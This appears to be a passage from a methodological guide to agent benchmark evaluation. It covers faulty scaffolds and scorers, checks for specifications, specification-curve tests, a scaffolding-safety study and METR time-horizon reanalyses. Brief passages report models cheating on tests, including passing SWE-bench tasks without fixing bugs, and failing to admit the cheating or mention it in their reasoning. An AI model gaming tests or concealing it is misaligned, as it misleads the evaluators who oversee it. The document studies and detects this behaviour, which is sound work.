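*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports two faults in ComtradeBench, a benchmark its own researchers built. The agent has to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, clean them and submit them. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, collected all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to decide. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

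The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of it, but did not compare the submitted records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.987 to both the correct records and a set of invented ones, and 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy log.

The researchers then tested each repair separately and both together. Seven models attempted one task, with five versions of the data, in the original scaffold and in a slim one that left every decision to the model. Each submission received two scores, one from the original scorer and one from a comparison with the true records. The second score is F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. Five of the models show the pattern:

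| Model | Original scaffold, original scorer | Original scaffold, true records | Slim scaffold, original scorer | Slim scaffold, true records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

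Repairing only the scorer left all the models tied, because the original scaffold produced identical submissions for every model. Repairing only the scaffold separated the models, but the original scorer still placed GPT-5 below Claude Fable 5 by 13 points, although both had submitted perfect records. It also gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions with no correct records.

Suppose an evaluator had pooled the four combinations as a small multiverse. GPT-5's median lead over GPT-4o would have been about 8 points, against 60 in the only specification without either fault. (The 60 comes from just five runs per model.)

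A repaired specification needs the same checks as a new one. The slim scaffold, itself a repair, required the model to write out every record. On a task with 750 rows, the limit on output length therefore capped F1 at 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others, regardless of how well they did the task. The researchers excluded that task.

Kapoor and colleagues dropped τ-bench's official scaffold from HAL because its worked examples came from the test itself. They found the leak only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when they used a language model to review the logs.

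The leak would not have been apparent from the scores alone. In Liu's figures, the leaked scaffold beat Tool-Calling for only five of nine models. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher with the leaked scaffold, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 16 points lower. This fault, too, could therefore have been mistaken for a model-scaffold interaction.

### Six checks, in order

The first check is to count how many runs reached the scorer, separately for each model and specification. Reporting "30% solved, 51% graded" would have exposed the HAL fault at once. Few evaluators publish this count. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. Most of the repositories dropped some of these runs without showing how many. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that an agent may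 hit a provider's rate limit and stop without reporting it, and the run is then scored as a wrong answer.

Next, the evaluator should read transcripts from tasks that the same model passes in one scaffold and fails in another, starting with the scaffolds whose results differ most. Agents can also fail a faulty task in every scaffold, so the evaluator should include some tasks that almost no agent solves. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which stronger models did worse. They gave language-model reviewers the prompt, log, submission and reference answer but not the score, then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions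 for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

Transcripts can also be wrong. HAL's scorer carried out the correct actions in the agent's environment to work out the right final state, and the software saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence appeared even though the agent had made no tool calls.

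The third check is a baseline with no model, such as a script that does nothing or follows a fixed rule. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that doing nothing solves 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because the right response to some requests leaves the database unchanged. On average, the 13 frontier models that Kirgis and colleagues tested solved 20.8% of the airline tasks in all five attempts. If both studies used the same version of the tasks, an agent that did nothing would have beaten that average.

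The evaluator can test the scorer by giving it one correct submission and several wrong ones: an empty one, an invented one, and a correct one with a single value changed. The correct submission should score strictly higher than the others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran this test on GAIA's scorer, which accepted all five correct answers and all five reformatted versions, and rejected all five invented ones. The test takes seconds and needs no model, but it can't show that the answer key is right.

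The fifth check is for cheating, which inflates scores most in specifications that make it easy, such as those with open internet access. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, reported in late 2025 that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. Even rare cheating can reverse a close comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini gained one percentage point by passing 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug.

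Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Every model examined in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't consistently admit it afterwards, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. CAISI uses language models as reviewers that read the actions as well as the reasoning, and these reviewers became more reliable once they could compare the actions with the intended solution. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, combined the verdicts of several models, and had people confirm the successful cases.

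All results should come from the same version of the scoring code and task data. Even a correct, announced fix can change a ranking. A correction to the grading of τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a correlation of 0.958). Comparing one agent's old score with another's new one could therefore show a gap of up to 12 points between equally capable agents. An evaluator who rescores old logs should first confirm that the original code reproduces the original scores.

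If a specification has not gone through one of these checks, the evaluator should record the check as "not done" and never as a pass.

### When to repair, exclude or keep a specification

A repair is the best option when it removes the fault without changing the claim. Scoring the Generalist's missing conversations is a good example, since it needs no new runs and uses the benchmark's own rule. The evaluator has to apply the repair to every model, including those whose scores looked right.

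If the fault has contaminated the runs and a repair would be too expensive, the specification should be excluded for all models. Rescoring the leaked scaffold's logs can't show what the models would have done without the test tasks in their prompts, so that scaffold would have to be rerun with clean examples or left out.

A specification that works as intended should stay in the analysis, even if its scores are low. Whether it works as intended can depend on the claim, as with strict parsing of tool calls. For example, the Generalist's abrupt exits would be real failures in a product that needs the agent to end each conversation properly.

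Analysts also need a rule for handling individual runs, especially those in which the agent cheated. CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and having the scorer mark them as failures if they are common. According to its *leaderboard integrity update*, Terminal-Bench scores them 0 on its leaderboard. It requires transcripts for all passing runs but not for failed ones, which helps to catch undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

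Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by cheating. Discarding those 10 runs gives a pass rate of 40/90, or 44%, while counting them as failures gives 40%. Neither figure safely supports a rule-out claim, because the agent might have solved the ten tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. The evaluator should close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

Exclusion rules can change results substantially. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks solved in all five attempts nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The excluded tasks must have averaged 1.6%. The search for faulty tasks began partly with tasks that agents failed, so removing the tasks it identified was likely to raise the average whether or not they were faulty. The case for the higher figure therefore depends on the manual check of each task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing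 for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared a rule that drops every flagged task with one that drops only those with major faults. Even the narrower rule changed scores enough to matter for rankings.

An evaluator who chooses how to handle faulty specifications after seeing the scores can determine which model wins, perhaps without meaning to. The plan should set out in advance the checks for every specification and what counts as failing. For example, it might require a repair whenever fewer than 95% of any model's runs reach the scorer. Someone who doesn't know which model would benefit should decide how to handle faults the plan doesn't cover.

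Masters and colleagues propose publishing each score with a "drops manifest" that lists what the analysis left out and the filters it applied. If reasonable people would still disagree about an exclusion, it is an analysis choice, and the multiverse should include the analysis both with and without it.

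## Building and testing the specification curve

After repairing or excluding the faulty specifications, an evaluator can put the remaining results into a specification curve. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate the same effect under every specification, plot the estimates in order of size, and test whether the whole set is compatible with no effect. Several software packages draw the plot, but Harvard Business School's overview of the method found none that ran the joint test, so researchers had to program it themselves.

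### Estimating and plotting the effects

The method's first example is a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind the published result, including which storms to drop as outliers, how to measure the femininity of a name and which regression model to fit. The reasonable options for these five decisions combine into 1,728 specifications.

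All the estimates need a common unit. Some specifications used an 11-point rating of each name's femininity and others classed the name as male or female, so the researchers converted every result into the number of extra deaths from a female name. For a claim that model A beats model B, the natural unit is A's pass rate minus B's, in percentage points. For a claim about a scaffold, it is the pass rate with that scaffold minus the rate with the comparison scaffold.

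The hurricane estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. A plot of all 1,728 would have been unreadable, so the researchers showed the 50 lowest, the 50 highest and 200 others drawn at random, with rows of marks underneath for the choices behind each one. Negative estimates required an unusual combination of choices, such as a linear regression that used the logarithm of storm damage and did not control for the year. Only 37 of the 1,728 estimates were statistically significant. Four published critiques had each attacked particular choices in the original analysis, but the curve made those disputes less important because changing almost any arbitrary choice made the result non-significant, even with the original set of storms.

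Estimates sorted by size form a rising curve even when they are pure noise, so the plot should show how much the curve would rise by chance alone. Simonsohn and colleagues add a band that shows this, computed from the same shuffled data as the joint test.

### The joint test

To create data in which names have no effect, the researchers shuffled the column of hurricane names and left everything else unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, sorted the estimates, and repeated the process 500 times. The band covers the middle 95% of the estimates at each rank, from smallest to largest.

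For a p-value, each curve has to be reduced to a single number. The p-value is then the share of shuffled datasets whose number is at least as extreme as the real one. The 2015 paper uses three such numbers: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant. It applies them to the hurricane claim and to two claims from an experiment that sent employers fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names:

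| Claim | Median effect | Same sign | Same sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Those applicants gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

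As the middle column shows, agreement between specifications can be misleading. Specifications that analyse the same data in slightly different ways tend to be wrong together. Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates had the same sign, but the shuffled data often produced similar agreement. All 90 callback estimates had the same sign, and the p-value was still 0.125. The researchers count exact ties as half, so all 90 must also have agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets.

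The evidence for lower callbacks is strong because of the size of the effect and the number of significant results. The evidence for the claim about better CVs is weaker, since only one of the three tests is significant. The hurricane results look like what chance would produce.

The test assumes only that the labels are exchangeable, so any hurricane could have received any name. It remains valid even if some of the analyses are faulty. In a later simulation with no true effect, Simonsohn and colleagues fitted a regression model that was wrong for the data, using five measures of the same cause. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint tests' false-positive rates were at or slightly above 5%. According to Harvard Business School's overview, the 2020 version of the method also replaced one statistic, the share of estimates with the same sign, with the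 average z-value, where a z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error.

### Swapping labels between agents

For a comparison of two models, the equivalent of shuffling is to swap their results within tasks. The evaluator tosses a coin for each task and, if it lands heads, swaps model A's results on that task with model B's under every specification. The evaluator then recalculates A's lead under each specification and repeats the process a few thousand times. If the models are equally good, either one could have produced either set of results, so the real curve should look like a typical curve from the swapped results.

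Swapping labels within each task preserves the differences in difficulty between tasks. Swapping all of a task's results together, including any repeated runs, preserves the correlation between specifications. If several tasks come from the same software project and tend to succeed or fail together, a single coin toss should decide whether to swap the labels for the whole project. To test a scaffold, the evaluator swaps the two scaffolds' labels within each task, for all the models together.

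Here is a small example with invented numbers. Two models attempt 50 tasks once in each of two scaffolds, and the evaluator scores every run twice, with hidden tests and with human reviewers. On 41 tasks, the models get the same result as each other under all four specifications. The table shows which model did better on the other nine, with the specifications in order of A's lead:

| Tasks | Fuller scaffold, tests | Minimal scaffold, tests | Fuller scaffold, reviewers | Minimal scaffold, reviewers |
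|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | A | A | A | A |
| 1 task | B | B | B | B |
| 1 task | Tie | A | Tie | A |
| 1 task | Tie | Tie | A | A |
| 1 task | Tie | Tie | Tie | A |
| A's lead in points | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| p-value on its own | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.039 |

Only nine tasks can change the result, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of swaps, few enough to check them all. The three statistics from the 2015 paper, with ties counted in full, give:

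- A's median lead is 10 points. In 40 of the 512 sets, one model or the other has a median lead at least that large (p = 0.078).
- A leads under all four specifications. The same model leads under all four in 322 of the 512 sets (p = 0.63).
- One specification gives a significant result. At least one does so in 28 of the 512 sets (p = 0.055).

An evaluator who reported only the last column would have had a significant result, but none of the joint tests is significant at the 0.05 level. Four wins out of four is also much weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still win all four specifications 63% of the time, because the same six tasks count in every column. Swapping the labels separately in each specification would have removed this dependence and given 9% instead.

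### A large application to safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, uses these methods to test whether a scaffold changes how safely a model answers. The October 2026 revision analyses 60,112 scored responses from six models: Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions come from four sets of benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them). The fourth set, XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

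Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is the plain loop described earlier, here with only simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call to the model, and combines the answers.

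| Configuration | Safe answers | Difference from direct, in points (95% interval) | Significant in the primary curve, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 12 of 18 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 15 of 18 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 18 of 18 |

The primary curve consists of the 18 specifications described earlier. Gringras plots the effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of safe answers for each unsafe one, and an odds ratio below 1 means the scaffold lowers those odds. For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62. Of the 384 exploratory specifications, 256 include map-reduce. It lowered the odds in 249 of those, and the decrease was significant in 233.

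Averaged over the benchmarks, ReAct and multi-agent setups were equivalent to direct prompting within the preregistered margin of 2 points. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 comparisons met that margin, three of them for ReAct.

Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, but the primary curve varies only three of them. Gringras also preregistered 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and a joint test with 500 permutations, but the revision has no joint test. The 18 significant results for map-reduce come from overlapping subsets of the same responses, so they are not 18 separate confirmations. A joint test would almost certainly have rejected the null for an effect this large and precise. For the other two scaffolds, it could have shown whether 12 or 15 significant results out of 18 would be surprising if the scaffold had no effect.

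### The conflicting multi-agent results

In the exploratory analysis, 74.2% of specifications show that the multi-agent scaffold significantly improves safety. The main analysis shows a small loss, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. A likely explanation is that the scaffold's effect depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Multi-agent effect, in points | Map-reduce effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
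| BBQ | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Weighting the benchmarks by their number of responses gives an average multi-agent effect of about −0.8 points. Without BBQ, it would be about +2.3. All 18 specifications in the primary curve include BBQ, because the only benchmarks any of them leave out are sycophancy and XSTest. If many of the exploratory specifications drop BBQ or give it less weight, the primary and exploratory results could both be correct.

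Even the loss on BBQ does not mainly reflect more prejudice. On questions that leave out the information needed to answer, where the right response is that nobody can tell, the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions where the passage gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic is instructed to look for bias, and in a separate experiment, stronger instructions of this kind made models more likely to say that they couldn't tell when they could. The benchmark counts that excessive caution as unsafe.

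### Why map-reduce scored worse

Much of the map-reduce result comes from how the scaffold passes on the question. Three of the four benchmark sets are multiple-choice, and splitting up a question usually removes the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the input to the first step included answer options. The options reached the first worker in no runs, the second in three and the third in five. The final step received the whole question again, but it was combining answers to questions without options.

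To test this explanation, Gringras added the options back to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due entirely to restoring them. Still, for at least some of the models, most of the apparent loss of safety came from the scaffold changing the question. The specification curve could not have shown this, because all 18 specifications used the same map-reduce runs.

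### How much the scoring rule mattered

The format of the question mattered about as much as the scaffold. In a separate experiment with 220 matched questions, models gave non-sycophantic answers 34% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 53% on open-ended ones. The best model also changed, from GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions (57%, against 42% for Opus) to Opus on open-ended ones (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2). A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the differences between formats combine the effects of format and scorer.

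Changing the scorer alone could reverse a finding. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by looking for keywords, and the revision uses a judge model, as the preregistration had specified. The change created, reversed or greatly altered four of five exploratory findings. For example, the measured share of the scaffolds' internal calls that leaked harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Six of the 29 listed choices concern scoring, but the primary curve varies only one of them, the treatment of unreadable answers.

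Gringras also found a scoring fault in a side experiment only by reading the answers, because the fault had not shown up in the specification curve. The scoring code looked for a single capital letter, so it counted a reply beginning "I can determine" as choosing option I. The gap between two commercial scaffolds was 48 points with this code and 15 once the code accepted only letters that were real options.

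### Safety answers and agent capability

The study measures how models answer questions about bias, truth and opinions, not whether agents can complete tasks. Even the scaffolded runs involve little agency. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool that could search only the prompt, and 24% of the ReAct records with usable logs contain a tool call. So the 7.3 points don't show how far a scaffold might move a coding score.

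Applying the same design to capability would mean replacing each answer with a full agent run. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, 60,112 runs would cost roughly $110,000. Gringras kept repeated answers similar by setting the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, but an agent can take a different path through a long task each time, so a capability study would also need reruns.

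### Objections to the statistics

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, doubt that a multiverse works well for drawing conclusions. They regard the analysis in the original multiverse paper, which Gelman co-wrote, mainly as a tool for criticising published studies. One of their concerns is that readers treat the most frequent result as the most probable. The specifications may not be equally plausible, and because they depend on one another, the evidence looks stronger than it is.

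Swapping whole tasks corrects the p-value for that dependence, but a plot with hundreds of points on one side of zero can still mislead readers. Adding a band from the swapped data to the plot helps. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. This is the right reading for a rule-out claim, where one high score matters more than many low ones, but in a typical comparison of two models it would let a single odd specification decide the outcome.

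The joint test checks only whether the data are compatible with no effect in any specification, so a rejection shows an effect in at least one specification. If A were 20 points better under half of the specifications and no better under the rest, the test could easily reject the null, but it would still be wrong to claim that A is better under every specification.

Counting significant results is a poor summary because the count depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose A leads by 3 points under every specification and the models get different results on 20% of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the lead is about √(0.2/100), or 4.5 points, so few specifications will be significant. With 2,000 tasks, it is 1 point, and most will be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows the same problem in real data, where ReAct's effect is significant in two-thirds of the primary specifications but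 averages under 1 point. Significance also changed between versions of the paper. The multi-agent effect was −0.6 points and not significant in the February version, then −0.8 points and significant after corrections to the data, but in both versions it was equivalent to zero within 2 points. It is more useful to report the median effect and the share of specifications in which the effect exceeds a margin that matters for the claim.

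Equal weights are hard to defend as well. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator adds three near-copies of the specification most favourable to A, each giving identical results. The median lead rises from 10 points to 14 and its p-value falls from 0.078 to 0.039, with no new information. The test still gives false positives at the stated rate for the new grid, so it doesn't protect against padding. The evaluator has to derive the weights from the claim and should fix them before the runs. As a simple check, the evaluator can recalculate the median with each option given equal weight, then with each option weighted by how often people use it.

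An average effect can also be close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the pooled rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points. But the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while the rate for Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A curve of pooled effects, or a joint test of that curve, would show almost nothing, even though map-reduce cut Opus's lead over Llama from 38 points to 2.4. Evaluators should therefore plot one curve per model or plot the difference between two models.

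Two teams can draw different specification curves from the same data. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute about teenagers' use of digital technology. One team ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any link with well-being was small. A second team doubted some of the choices, ran its own analysis of the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link between girls' social media use and well-being. The second team had asked a more specific question, about one group and one kind of technology. Testing either curve could not settle which question was right, but the published lists of choices make it easy to find where the teams disagree.

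### What multilevel models add

The specification curve displays the spread of the estimates without separating real variation from noise. A multilevel model can do this by analysing all the runs at once. For a comparison of models A and B, it might take the form

log-odds of success = task effect + specification effect + m × (average gap + extra gap under this specification)

where m is 1 for A and 0 for B. The model estimates the average gap and also the standard deviation of the extra gaps, which measures how much A's advantage really depends on the specification.

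A rough correction for rerun noise needs only arithmetic. Suppose A's measured lead averages 8 points over ten scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 6 points between scaffolds, and each lead has a standard error of 5 points from rerun variation. If that noise is independent across scaffolds, the standard deviation of the true leads is about √(6² − 5²) = 3.3 points, and noise accounts for around 70% of the variance in the curve. The true lead in another scaffold of the same kind would usually lie between about 1 and 15 points, ignoring the uncertainty in the average itself. Without the correction, the range would have been −4 to 20, and the evaluator might have wrongly concluded that the models' ranking often reverses between scaffolds.

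The multilevel model also pulls extreme estimates towards the average, more strongly when they are based on few runs. This makes the best and worst specifications less misleading. But the model assumes that the specifications resemble a random sample from some wider population, and with only two or three scaffolds, it can't estimate well how much results vary between them. Generalizability theory had the same weakness with the public leaderboards.

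When specifications differ only in an analysis choice, such as the scoring rule, they use the same runs, so their results share most of their noise. A statistical model that treats those results as independent evidence will understate the uncertainty. The evaluator can instead fit the model once for each scoring rule and compare the results, or resample whole tasks and repeat every analysis on each new sample.

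Gringras planned a model with a separate baseline for each question, then switched to an ordinary logistic regression with standard errors that allow for repeated use of the same questions. This regression is suitable for estimating a scaffold's average effect. Separate interaction tests confirmed that scaffold effects differed between AI models, but a multilevel model with varying scaffold effects would also have estimated how much they differed.

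### What post-selection methods add

Researchers often want to highlight one specification after seeing all the results. Post-selection methods adjust its p-value for that choice. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of specifications. In the invented example, that gives 4 × 0.039 = 0.156. This is too severe because the four specifications are too closely related to be treated as four independent tests.

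The "minP" method uses the swapped data instead. For each set of swaps, the evaluator calculates the p-value under every specification and records the smallest. The adjusted p-value is the share of sets in which that smallest value is at least as low as the smallest p-value from the real data. In the example, 28 of the 512 sets contain a p-value of 0.039 or less, so the adjusted value is 0.055. The correction is small here because the specifications overlap heavily, and it would be larger if their results were more independent.

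Unlike the joint test, an adjusted p-value applies to a particular specification, so it is useful when the claim names one, such as "A beats B in the developer's scaffold". The adjustment is valid only if it covers every specification the evaluator tried, including any scaffold dropped after a disappointing pilot. It also doesn't correct the estimate. A's 14-point lead in the most favourable specification is probably too large, because the evaluator picked it for being the largest. Fresh tasks would give a fairer estimate.

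## METR's time horizons under different choices

METR, a non-profit research group, publishes one of the most widely cited measures of AI agents, the 50% time horizon. An agent's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR has released its run data, and both METR and outside analysts have recalculated the horizons in different ways, so the measure is a good case for testing how much analysis choices matter.

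A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually work several times faster. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

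### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. A later version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. The tasks range from decisions that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, to software and machine learning projects that take up to 30 hours. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks while being timed, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When it has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates the length.

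Each agent attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR converts the results to passes and failures and fits a logistic curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

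80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 1 would raise it to 3 hours. Because the curve has only two parameters, the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements.

METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To compute the confidence interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. METR repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval accounts for variation between reruns and for chance in which tasks are in the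 suite, but not for the choice of curve or errors in the human times.

### Recalculating the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That month, Alexander Barry of METR recalculated the horizons under a range of other choices.

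METR had just corrected a mistake in its analysis. The fitting code used regularisation that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The old setting was an error that nobody defends, so a multiverse analysis should not include it.

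The choice of curve affects the estimated time horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model manages 90%, the fit is penalized heavily, which leads to a shallower curve. To illustrate this, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

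Barry tried 11 other methods, including a curve that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks, one that gives every model the same slope, and a simple moving average. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry then left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 works out to about 8.4 hours.

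About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The scores therefore look genuine, but a few tasks still account for nearly five hours of Opus 4.6's horizon.

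The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because the highest values in noisy data are usually overestimates. To estimate how this noise affects the horizons, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds increasing amounts of noise to the task lengths, refits the curve each time, and extends the trend back to zero noise.

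This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the estimate is rough. Adding as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. Simply capping all tasks at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, but that partly reflects which choices Barry examined. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that average human times would be about 25% longer with the arithmetic mean than with the geometric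 mean.

### Why choices matter more near the end of the task suite

Even after METR (2026) added more long tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, and none over 30 hours, so the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on the fitted slope.

If an agent passes half of the tasks that take about 10 hours, a curve that matches this result gives a horizon of 10 hours whatever its slope. If a stronger agent passes 70% of those tasks, its horizon is beyond 10 hours, where there are few tasks to show how quickly success falls. A slope of 1 puts the horizon at 23 hours, and a slope of 0.6 puts it at 41. The slope depends partly on very short tasks, so a few failures on one-minute tasks can add hours to the estimate.

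A robustness check can go out of date. Kwa and colleagues varied the regularisation in 2025 and found that it hardly affected the trend in time horizons. A year later, correcting the regularisation changed some models' horizons by up to 20%.

### What a crossed analysis would add

Barry's note mostly varies one choice at a time. It does, however, apply the noise correction to several curves, once with all the tasks and once with only the private ones. Working back from the reported percentages gives 16 specifications for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours:

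| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's standard) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, allowing for rare failures on easy tasks | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, same slope for every model | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

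The published figure is the highest of the 16, and the median is about 7.1 hours. The choices also interact. Alone, the shared slope lowers the horizon by 30%, the private tasks by 40% and the noise correction by 36%. Multiplying these effects gives 3.2 hours for all three together, but the actual figure is 5.6 hours. With a shared slope, the noise correction lowers the horizon by only 6%, probably because both changes limit how far noise can flatten the curve for Opus 4.6.

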